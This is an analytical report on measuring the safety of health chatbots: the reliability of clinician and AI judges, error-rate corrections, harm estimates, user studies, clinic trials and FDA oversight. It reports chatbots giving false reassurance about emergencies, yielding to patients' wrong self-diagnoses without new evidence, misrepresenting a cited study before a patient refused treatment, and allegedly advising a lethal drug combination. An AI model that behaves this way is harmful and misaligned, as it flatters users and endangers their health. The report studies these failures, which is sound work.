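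Clinicians on a small panel can perform very differently. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of risk. Their kappa (κ) against the agreed answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means perfect agreement. A company that hired just one of them as its marker could have got very different results depending on which one it chose.

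Kappa becomes unreliable when errors are rare. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, the raters gave identical clinical-risk scores to 98.2% of 110 chatbot answers about vascular disease and surgery, yet kappa was only 0.491, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1. Nearly all the answers had the same score, so a couple of disagreements determined the result. The raw percentage is also misleading, because a marker who passes everything looks accurate when dangerous answers are rare. The useful figures are the marker's sensitivity (the share of bad answers that the marker flags) and specificity (the share of acceptable answers that the marker passes).

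### AI models as judges

A clinician who spent five minutes on each answer would need 2,500 hours to mark 30,000 answers, so many researchers use an AI model as the judge. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found 49 healthcare studies that did so. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the others had a median of three. GPT models served as judges in 36. A judge from the same model family as the chatbot may share its gaps in knowledge and therefore pass the errors the chatbot tends to make.

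AI judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 69.3% of 88 pilot conversations as "Strong", the best of three grades. Two medically trained annotators, after settling their disagreements, gave that grade to 47.7%. The paper also made the judge look more reliable by counting a match with either annotator as agreement. On the accuracy of evidence, GPT-5-mini agreed with one annotator 64.8% of the time and with the other 62.5%, but it agreed with at least one of them 80.7% of the time.

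Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, found the opposite problem. He tested whether a more cautious prompt stopped four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from giving definite answers on too little information. According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found an improvement of only 13.1 percentage points, compared with the main judge's 24.7. Three physicians then marked a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts. Measured against their marks, the main judge had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%, meaning that it flagged every answer the physicians considered unsafe and 45% of those they considered safe.

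Using several AI judges helps less than one might hope. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median score for each kind. The panel flagged as critical 13.4% of the answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but the correlation between any two judges' scores was only 0.23 to 0.53. The most lenient judge had also written all the answers. No physician checked the verdicts, so the 13.4% is not an error rate. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa suspect that their own worked example of a critical answer is a false alarm.

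They also cite a study by Nasser in which each AI judge was consistent with itself, but agreement between judges' scores was 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern, with judges repeating their own verdicts 86% of the time and agreeing with one another 76% of the time. Running one judge repeatedly can therefore make its verdicts look more certain than they are. Taking the median of several judges' scores removes individual quirks but not errors that most of the judges share. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians in which pooling the judges' verdicts improved agreement only slightly.

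AI judges do best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge sorted answers to real patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (κ = 0.852). This is encouraging for tests of emergency advice, where clinicians can list in advance what a safe answer must contain. But a judge that is wrong 7% of the time cannot measure a 1% error rate on its own.

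### Correcting for the marker's mistakes

When errors are rare, a small share of false alarms can outnumber the real errors. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

true error rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

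Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of a chatbot's answers as bad. The true error rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Among 10,000 answers, about 114 are bad, and the judge flags 102 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,886 acceptable answers, so two-thirds of its 300 flags are false alarms.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be 2.2% at a specificity of 99% and zero at 97%. Testers have to estimate specificity from answers that clinicians have also marked. If the judge wrongly flagged 4 of 200 acceptable answers, its true specificity could be anywhere from 95% to 99.5%, and the corrected error rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.8%.

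Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If clinicians check the judge on 1,000 acceptable answers and 100 bad ones, the corrected rate is 1.1%, plus or minus about one percentage point. Having the judge mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 acceptable answers. If the clinicians had instead marked 1,100 random answers themselves, the margin of error would have been about 0.6 points. When errors are rare, a cheap judge with a correction can therefore give a less precise estimate than the clinicians needed to calibrate it would give on their own.

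The correction also fails if the judge's accuracy varies. Applied to Afrasyab's results with a specificity of 55%, the formula gives an unsafe rate of 7.8% for the ordinary prompt and minus 37% for the cautious one. A negative rate is impossible, so the judge must have been more accurate on the cautious answers than on the sample that the physicians marked. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using a single calibration for two models can make the better one look worse, with a seemingly conclusive confidence interval. On a set of biology questions, one judge's Youden index was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Testers should therefore calibrate the judge separately for each model, and again when a company updates its model.

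An AI judge is better used as a first screen. Clinicians could check all 300 answers it flagged, which removes the false alarms without any formula, and a random 1,000 of the 9,700 it passed. If they confirmed 102 of the flagged answers and found one bad answer in the sample, the error rate among the 10,000 would be between about 1.0% and 1.6%. This takes 1,300 clinician marks, slightly more than the calibration did. It works best with a judge that flags too much, like Afrasyab's, although clinicians would then have to check 45% of all acceptable answers, which would be expensive.

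Clinicians make mistakes too, so more than one should mark each severe case. If three markers each have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote has a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 99.9%. Real markers tend to make mistakes on the same borderline cases, so the gain will be smaller. Requiring all three to agree, as NOHARM did before calling an error severe, would nearly eliminate false alarms but reduce sensitivity to 73% in this example.

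### What to fix in advance and report

A company that keeps repeating a small test can eventually pass it by chance. A model that misses 10% of emergencies has an 11% chance of missing no more than 2 out of 50. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one such result is 69%. Testers should therefore publish their plan before the test and report every attempt.

Two guidelines from 2025 cover what researchers should report. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, present CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. They had reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice, and fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is for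 studies that measure how accurately an AI system makes a diagnosis. Researchers who report the sensitivity and specificity of AI triage have reason to use both. Afrasyab also drew on STARD-AI to report how well his AI judge matched the physicians. This makes sense because a judge that sorts answers into safe and unsafe is a kind of diagnostic test.

The table shows the main decisions for a test of urgent symptoms and the related CHART items.

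| Decision | Example | CHART item |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with the dates of all questions | 3a, 6b |
| Comparator | Telephone triage nurses given the same cases | 2b |
| Correct answers | Urgency agreed by three clinicians before they see any reply | 7a |
| Markers | Three clinicians who do not know which system answered | 7b |
| Number of cases | 980 different emergencies, for a two-point margin | 8 |
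| Analysis | Miss rate with a confidence interval that allows for clustering | 9a |
| Harmful answers | Every severe error, described individually | 10b, 10c |
| Plan | Published before the first question | 12d |

CHART has no separate item for the size of a margin or the accuracy of an AI judge, so a plan should add both. CHART also guides reporting and does not set a standard of quality. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* followed CHART where its records allowed, and reports 15 queries, no protocol and no sample-size calculation. These details show readers how little such a test could prove. Even if 15 independent answers had contained no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as 18%.

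## Estimating how many patients are harmed

Most wrong answers injure nobody. A conversation leads to injury only if the question bears on a decision, the answer is wrong in a way that matters, the person follows it, nothing corrects the mistake in time, and the resulting action or delay does damage. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, gives the expected share of conversations that end in injury. A fair estimate then subtracts the harm that the chatbot prevents.

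### Injuries caused and injuries prevented

In the running example, all 100,000 people have a new symptom and are deciding what to do about it. System A wrongly tells 50 people with an emergency that they do not need urgent care. The formula is then

people harmed = missed emergencies × share who delay care because of the answer × share of those people whom the delay harms

The second factor covers both following the answer and not being corrected, because someone whose sister drives them to hospital anyway does not delay. Suppose that 20% to 60% of the 50 people delay, and that the delay harms 5% to 20% of those who do. Both ranges are assumptions. The expected number harmed is then between 0.5 (5% of 10 people) and 6 (20% of 30 people). The example for ISO 14971 gave a higher figure, 10 per 100,000, because it assumed that every missed emergency led to a delay.

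If a person would have stayed at home anyway, the system's answer does not cause the delay. In the earlier example, people left to their own judgement missed 300 of the 1,000 emergencies. If System A is equally likely to miss anyone's emergency, 15 of its 50 misses concern people who would have stayed at home anyway, and 35 concern people who would otherwise have gone for care. The assumption that 30 people delay because of the answer is therefore close to the maximum of 35.

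The chatbot can also help the 300 people who would have waited. System A tells 95% of them, or 285, to seek urgent care. The table uses the same assumed ranges for the share who go because of this advice and the share who avoid harm by going earlier.

| Per 100,000 conversations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 50 | 200 |
| People who delay because of the answer | 10 to 30 | 40 to 120 |
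| People harmed by the delay | 0.5 to 6 | 2 to 24 |
| People who would have waited but are told to go | 285 | 240 |
| People who go because of the answer | 57 to 171 | 48 to 144 |
| People saved from harm | 2.9 to 34 | 2.4 to 29 |

If 40% of people follow either kind of advice and delay harms 10%, System A harms 2 people and saves 11.4, a net gain of 9.4. System B harms 8 and saves 9.6, a net gain of 1.6.

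If delay is equally dangerous for both groups, the share of people it harms affects the size of the net effect but not whether the effect is good or bad. That depends on whether people follow warnings as readily as reassurance. System A does more good than harm if the share of people who act on a correct warning is more than about 18% of the share who delay after false reassurance (50/285). For System B, the threshold is about 83% (200/240), so it could do net harm if people are somewhat less willing to follow advice to go to hospital than advice to stay at home.

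Needless visits can also injure people, through unnecessary scans or treatment. If people's own judgement would have led to 9,900 needless visits and 40% of users follow System A's advice, System A adds about 4,000 needless visits overall. If we also assume that one in 10,000 of these extra visits causes a serious complication, they injure 0.4 people. This is small compared with the 11.4 people saved, but close to the low estimate for missed emergencies.

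### Scaling up, and the inputs that matter most

Suppose people have a million conversations a day with System A about new symptoms. Roughly 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day, so that would be one conversation for every 40 of them. Under the same assumptions, System A would harm 5 to 60 people a day, or about 1,800 to 22,000 a year, and save 29 to 342 people a day from harm. A newspaper could accurately report that System A causes thousands of injuries a year, even though it prevents several times as many.

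The next table changes one input at a time, starting from 2 people harmed per 100,000 conversations.

| Input | Range | People harmed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that are emergencies | 0.1% to 5% | 0.2 to 10 |
| Miss rate | 5% to 20% | 2 to 8 |
| Share of missed people whom the answer delays | 20% to 60% | 1 to 3 |
| Share of delayed people whom the delay harms | 5% to 20% | 1 to 4 |

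The prevalence of emergencies affects the estimate most because it is the least certain input. When prevalence is higher, a good system saves more people and also harms more. The harm from delay has a slightly larger effect than the share of patients who delay care after a missed emergency. This harm also varies greatly between diseases, since a few hours matter far more for a stroke than for a kidney stone, so a better estimate would use a separate figure for each type of emergency.

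### What happens when people use the models themselves

This calculation should use the miss rate for people using the chatbot, which can differ greatly from the rate for the chatbot alone. Bean and colleagues measured both in a randomised experiment. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

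Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through one or two scenarios each, as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

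| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used chatbots. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

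The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people. The researchers read 30 transcripts. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

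The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. In people's final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, which is only slightly higher, so people could do little to pick out the right suggestions.

If System A's sensitivity fell by the same proportion as the models' ability to name a relevant condition did, it would drop from 95% to about 69%. System A would then miss about 313 emergencies instead of 50, slightly more than people miss on their own, and the estimate of people harmed would rise to between 3 and 38 per 100,000. This is only a rough illustration, because a model can recommend the right level of care without naming the right condition.

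The participants were not ill, and they worked from a written description. Someone in real pain might answer questions more fully, or might be too frightened to. The models are also more than two years old. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer ones, though without human users, and their results suggest that missing information is still a problem. When the models could answer freely and the cases were in a patient's wording, 103 of the 137 under-triage judgements were for versions that gave only symptoms and history.

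Tests without human participants poorly predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues found several cases in which a model scored above 80% on related exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. When they replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the human participants. The simulated results also only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A company that relies on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well its product works.

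### Do people follow wrong answers?

People often recognise a wrong answer, but not reliably. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers in August 2025, five of them inaccurate. Between 11% and 36% of participants mistook each inaccurate answer for an accurate one, with an average of 23%. The two inaccurate answers that misled the most people were about headache with disturbed vision (36%) and chest pain (27%), where a mistake could be most dangerous. The researchers decided which answers were accurate, and no clinician checked their decisions.

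*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that participants were less able to tell good answers from bad ones. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a much older model, and four physicians had sorted them by accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their tendency to follow the advice at 4.00 for the more accurate AI answers, 3.85 for the less accurate ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers. The differences were not statistically significant.

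Both studies asked people to imagine what they would do, which may differ from what they do when they actually have a symptom such as chest pain. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, notes the same weakness in experiments on symptom assessment, some of which found that people intended to follow chatbots' advice less than physicians'.

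Some experiments recorded decisions instead, though not by patients. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants answered general knowledge questions and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI model. They reversed 58.3% of the answers that conflicted with the advice. The advice was right only 62% of the time, and participants' overall accuracy hardly changed.

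In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been right without help gave up their answer 35.4% of the time when a model's advice was wrong. Those who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, so correct advice was about 1.8 times as persuasive as wrong advice. If patients responded to correct warnings and false reassurance in the same ratio, both System A and System B would do more good than harm. But patients are less able to spot a mistake because they know less about medicine, so their ratio is probably lower.

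Citations made the physicians worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Part of this difference may arise because physicians already convinced by an answer were more likely to think its sources supported it.

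These results make 20% to 60% a plausible range for the share of people who delay, but they do not establish it, because none of the experiments involved people deciding whether to seek care for their own emergency.

Warnings can reduce reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about risks lowered trust in AI models without making people more confident about when to rely on them. If a warning cut the share of people who followed any of System A's advice from 40% to 20%, it would prevent one injury per 100,000 conversations but allow 5.7 that the advice would have prevented. Denecke and Gabarron also found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Naming the symptoms that should send someone to hospital, whatever the AI says, would probably be more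 useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

People often have their own explanation for their symptoms, and a chatbot may adopt it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on nine models with 1,391 cases. An AI model played a patient who insisted over three turns on a particular wrong diagnosis without reporting any new symptoms. The models changed their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one.

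The two current consumer models did better. For the close diagnoses, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the patient's belief in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude never accepted an invented disease, while Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model whose weights are public, did so half the time. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close diagnoses, often to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Evidently, the patient's disagreement could change its answer even without new evidence.

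Older models could lose much more accuracy. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models with simulated patients who emphasised the details that fitted a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing on four-option questions. Telling the models to watch for bias helped little. Having a separate reasoning model read the conversation and make the diagnosis raised accuracy by 10 to 39 percentage points for most models.

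A change of diagnosis does not always change how urgently someone needs care, and simulated patients may be more stubborn than real ones. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that System A is equally likely to miss anyone's emergency. The people who would have waited often believe that nothing serious is wrong, and they may pass that belief on to the chatbot. If System A's sensitivity were 80% for these 300 people, the ones it could help most, it would warn 240 of them instead of the 285 expected from its 95% average.

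### Results from clinics

The largest studies of real care look at AI use by clinicians, not by patients. They are useful mainly because some of them tracked patient outcomes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Half of the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checked their notes during the visit and displayed a red alert for serious problems. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

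Those errors were in records, but the study also asked patients how they felt. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients responded. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In the first month, the clinicians ignored many red alerts. They ignored fewer after Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues, so even trained staff may need encouragement to follow a correct warning.

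*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), a later randomised trial in the same network, measured health directly in 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool improved clinicians' notes, and reviewers were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment appropriate when clinicians had it.

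Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Hospital admissions and deaths were similar in the two groups (14 with the tool and 17 without), and an independent review attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The running example shows how large a trial of a chatbot would have to be. One extra failure per 1,000 patients equals 100 per 100,000, far more than the estimated 0.5 to 6 people harmed by System A. Under the middle assumptions, delay would harm 30 of every 100,000 people who relied on their own judgement and 20.6 of every 100,000 who used System A. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 450,000 conversations in each group. A company with a million such conversations a day could recruit that many people, but would also have to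 find out what happened to them.

Feedback from an AI model can improve a health worker's notes without necessarily improving the patient's care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics who wrote a plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from an AI model. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests did not show that the revised plans detected more disease. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. A physician then treated every patient, so the study did not measure how the AI feedback affected patients' health.

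| Study | Who used the AI | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Public, with invented cases | Choice of care | No better than the control group |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians | Errors in records | 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians | Patients' reports of their health | No significant difference |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Health workers | Quality of plans, test results | Better on paper, little or no improvement otherwise |
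| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference |

Researchers have also begun to run randomised trials of chatbots for patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026, one of a chatbot that helps people move from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot that a community helped to design. Both chatbots are narrower than a general-purpose model, so even good results would be limited evidence of what happens when someone at home asks ChatGPT about chest pain.

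### Case reports and incident databases

Individual cases show that a wrong answer from an AI can lead to injury. Joe Riley, an American with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, used several AI tools to research his illness. As Manoranjan and colleagues recount, he came to believe in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study that the AI had cited and misrepresented, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

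A correction was available in this case, but Riley trusted the AI's account more. The AI's effect on the outcome is harder to determine, because one case cannot show what would have happened without it. In an account in the AI Incident Database, Riley's son writes that the AI likely hastened his father's decline. Genetic Literacy Project's *Relying on your doctor or AI miracle cure, death and debilitation?* (2026), which reprints part of a New York Times report, adds that Riley was sceptical of doctors and might have refused treatment anyway.

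Lawsuits are weaker evidence because they begin with one side's account. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) describes a complaint against OpenAI over the death of a 19-year-old. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him to take a lethal combination of the plant-based drug kratom and the sedative Xanax. A court would have to establish what the chatbot told him and whether that caused his death.

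Researchers cannot calculate a rate of harm from a collection of such cases, because an incident database contains neither the number of people harmed nor the number who received advice that could have harmed them. Twenty deaths listed in a year would mean 200 actual deaths if one in ten were reported, and 20,000 if one in 1,000 were. Some cases are also more likely to be reported than others. Riley's family had months of conversations and medical records to examine, whereas the family of someone who dies of a heart attack after a brief exchange with an AI model may never learn about the exchange.

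Reports of benefit, like reports of harm, depend on what people notice and choose to tell, so counting the stories on each side wouldn't show how often AI helps or harms patients. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with catching a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. Another Michigan Public (2026) report quotes a cancer survivor who often hears of AI identifying rare conditions.

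Cases are more useful for finding kinds of harm that a calculation leaves out. Riley had a diagnosis and a doctor, and the damage came from months of refusing treatment. No test of triage would have detected this, because no emergency was missed. Estimating such harm would require a separate calculation, starting with the number of people who ask a chatbot whether to accept a treatment and how often its answer leads them to refuse one they need.

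## What regulators ask of health chatbots before and after release

A company can release a general-purpose chatbot in the United States without showing any regulator how often it misses an emergency. The same is broadly true in the European Union and the United Kingdom, because all three regulate software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In August 2026 the FDA began consulting on what evidence to ask for when a medical device uses generative AI.

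### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, covers foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Their developers generally do not intend them as medical devices. Another company that builds a device on one of these models has to show that its own product is safe and effective.

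A maker's description of its product is important evidence of intended use, but the FDA can also consider advertising and the circumstances of sale. A notice that a chatbot is "not for diagnosis" helps the maker but would not cancel out an advertisement promising to diagnose rashes. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advises companies to consider what their software realistically tells users as well as what they claim about it.

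Consumer chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive. A start-up that sells a chest pain checker to 10,000 people may need authorisation, while a company whose chatbot answers the same question for millions does not. This difference is hard to justify by risk, because the harm depends on what people do with the answer, not on the company's stated purpose for the product.

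The FDA also has little experience with generative AI in devices. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was generative. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. The disagreement may be about definitions, because the FDA's 2024 briefing counts a device as generative only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality.

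### The January 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, and so from device regulation, provided that a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it under the updated guidance.

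In January, the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A chatbot for patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because patients are not health professionals and usually cannot check the reasoning.

The other guidance covers general wellness products, which encourage healthy habits, carry little risk and make no claims about treating disease. The FDA has loosened some limits on what qualifies. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. The feature turns users' readings into wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA.

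The same model can therefore fall into three legal categories. It may be decision support software excluded from device regulation when it advises a doctor, a wellness product when it suggests a daily walk, and a general-purpose chatbot when someone asks it about chest pain. Wrong answers about chest pain are the most dangerous of the three, but neither guidance document was written to cover that use. The company avoids device regulation in that case only because it has not declared a medical purpose.

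### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft or final guidance, proposes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. It sets no numerical limit on errors, and companies would choose their own acceptance criteria before testing. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA does not discuss how companies should derive those criteria.

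The FDA suggests assessing risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- giving information without directing the user, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease
- directing the user to act, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
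- acting under a professional's supervision
- acting with full autonomy

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Innolitics ranks advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low severity and advice about whether chest pain needs an emergency department as high. Among products that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

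The FDA would judge how directive a product is by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" or avoiding words such as "should" may not make advice any less directive (Hall Render). A conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the FDA is considering whether to assess whole conversations. It may rank software for patients as riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

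This approach suits chatbots better than one based on the maker's declared purpose, but it does not set an acceptable error rate. Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is only partly right, because an autonomous product's errors are more likely to cause harm but are not necessarily more frequent. Systems A and B would have the same position on both axes, although one misses four times as many emergencies as the other. The axes help determine how much evidence a company should provide, but someone still has to decide what that evidence must show.

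Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has not linked positions on the grid to particular amounts of evidence or to its three device classes. The FDA has also not settled which generative AI functions are devices, so even adopting every idea in its discussion paper would not bring ordinary chatbots under regulation.

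### Testing software as if it were a clinician

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evaluating generative AI devices before release. It reasons that nobody can test every input to such a device, just as medical schools cannot test a student on every patient. Schools instead test a range of skills and then supervise the student's practice. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the test would cover the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model.

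The first stage is benchmarking, or testing without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that companies would choose from according to the product's purpose and risk. One is how well the software recognises emergencies, including how quickly it responds as a patient's condition worsens and whether it reassures people too readily. Others cover asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, giving consistent answers to reworded questions, and serving people with different dialects and levels of literacy. Declining too many questions and sending too many people to hospital both count as failures.

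These ten elements would reveal several faults that researchers have found in chatbots, such as the crisis banner that disappeared when a patient mentioned normal blood test results. But a chatbot could have a good average across the ten and still get a dangerous result on one, so emergency recognition would need its own pass mark.

Clinical confirmation, the second stage, would show whether the product works in realistic use. The FDA describes five methods:

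1. Testing the software on past patients' records or messages.
2. Running it alongside normal care without letting its answers affect patients, known as shadow deployment.
3. Having trained actors play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Conducting a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study, but for a chatbot that advises the public, the first two methods leave out the most important source of error, the interaction with the user. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. A new model could draft replies in the background while an older one talks to patients, but the patients would be answering the older model's questions. Actors can respond to the new model, but they know better than a worried parent which symptoms matter. A chatbot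 that gives urgent advice should therefore also have to pass a test with ordinary users.

The FDA suggests two comparators for many of these devices. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes them as a panel of qualified clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" and "a median clinician in practice". They lead to very different error limits. A model can at best match the panel, because the panel's consensus serves as the answer key, but it can outperform a median clinician. A limit based on the median clinician would allow a model to miss as many emergencies as that clinician does. The FDA also asks whether the clinician should be a generalist or a specialist, and says that some products should be compared with a clinician using the software.

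### Accepting more uncertainty before release

According to the paper, the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at release if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for gradual declines in performance.

Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. It says that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that no study would have predicted. The firm sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of such devices, so it has an interest in cheaper authorisation, but its argument is reasonable for software that changes every few months. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the exchange. The agency's guidance already allows data collected after release to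 settle some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

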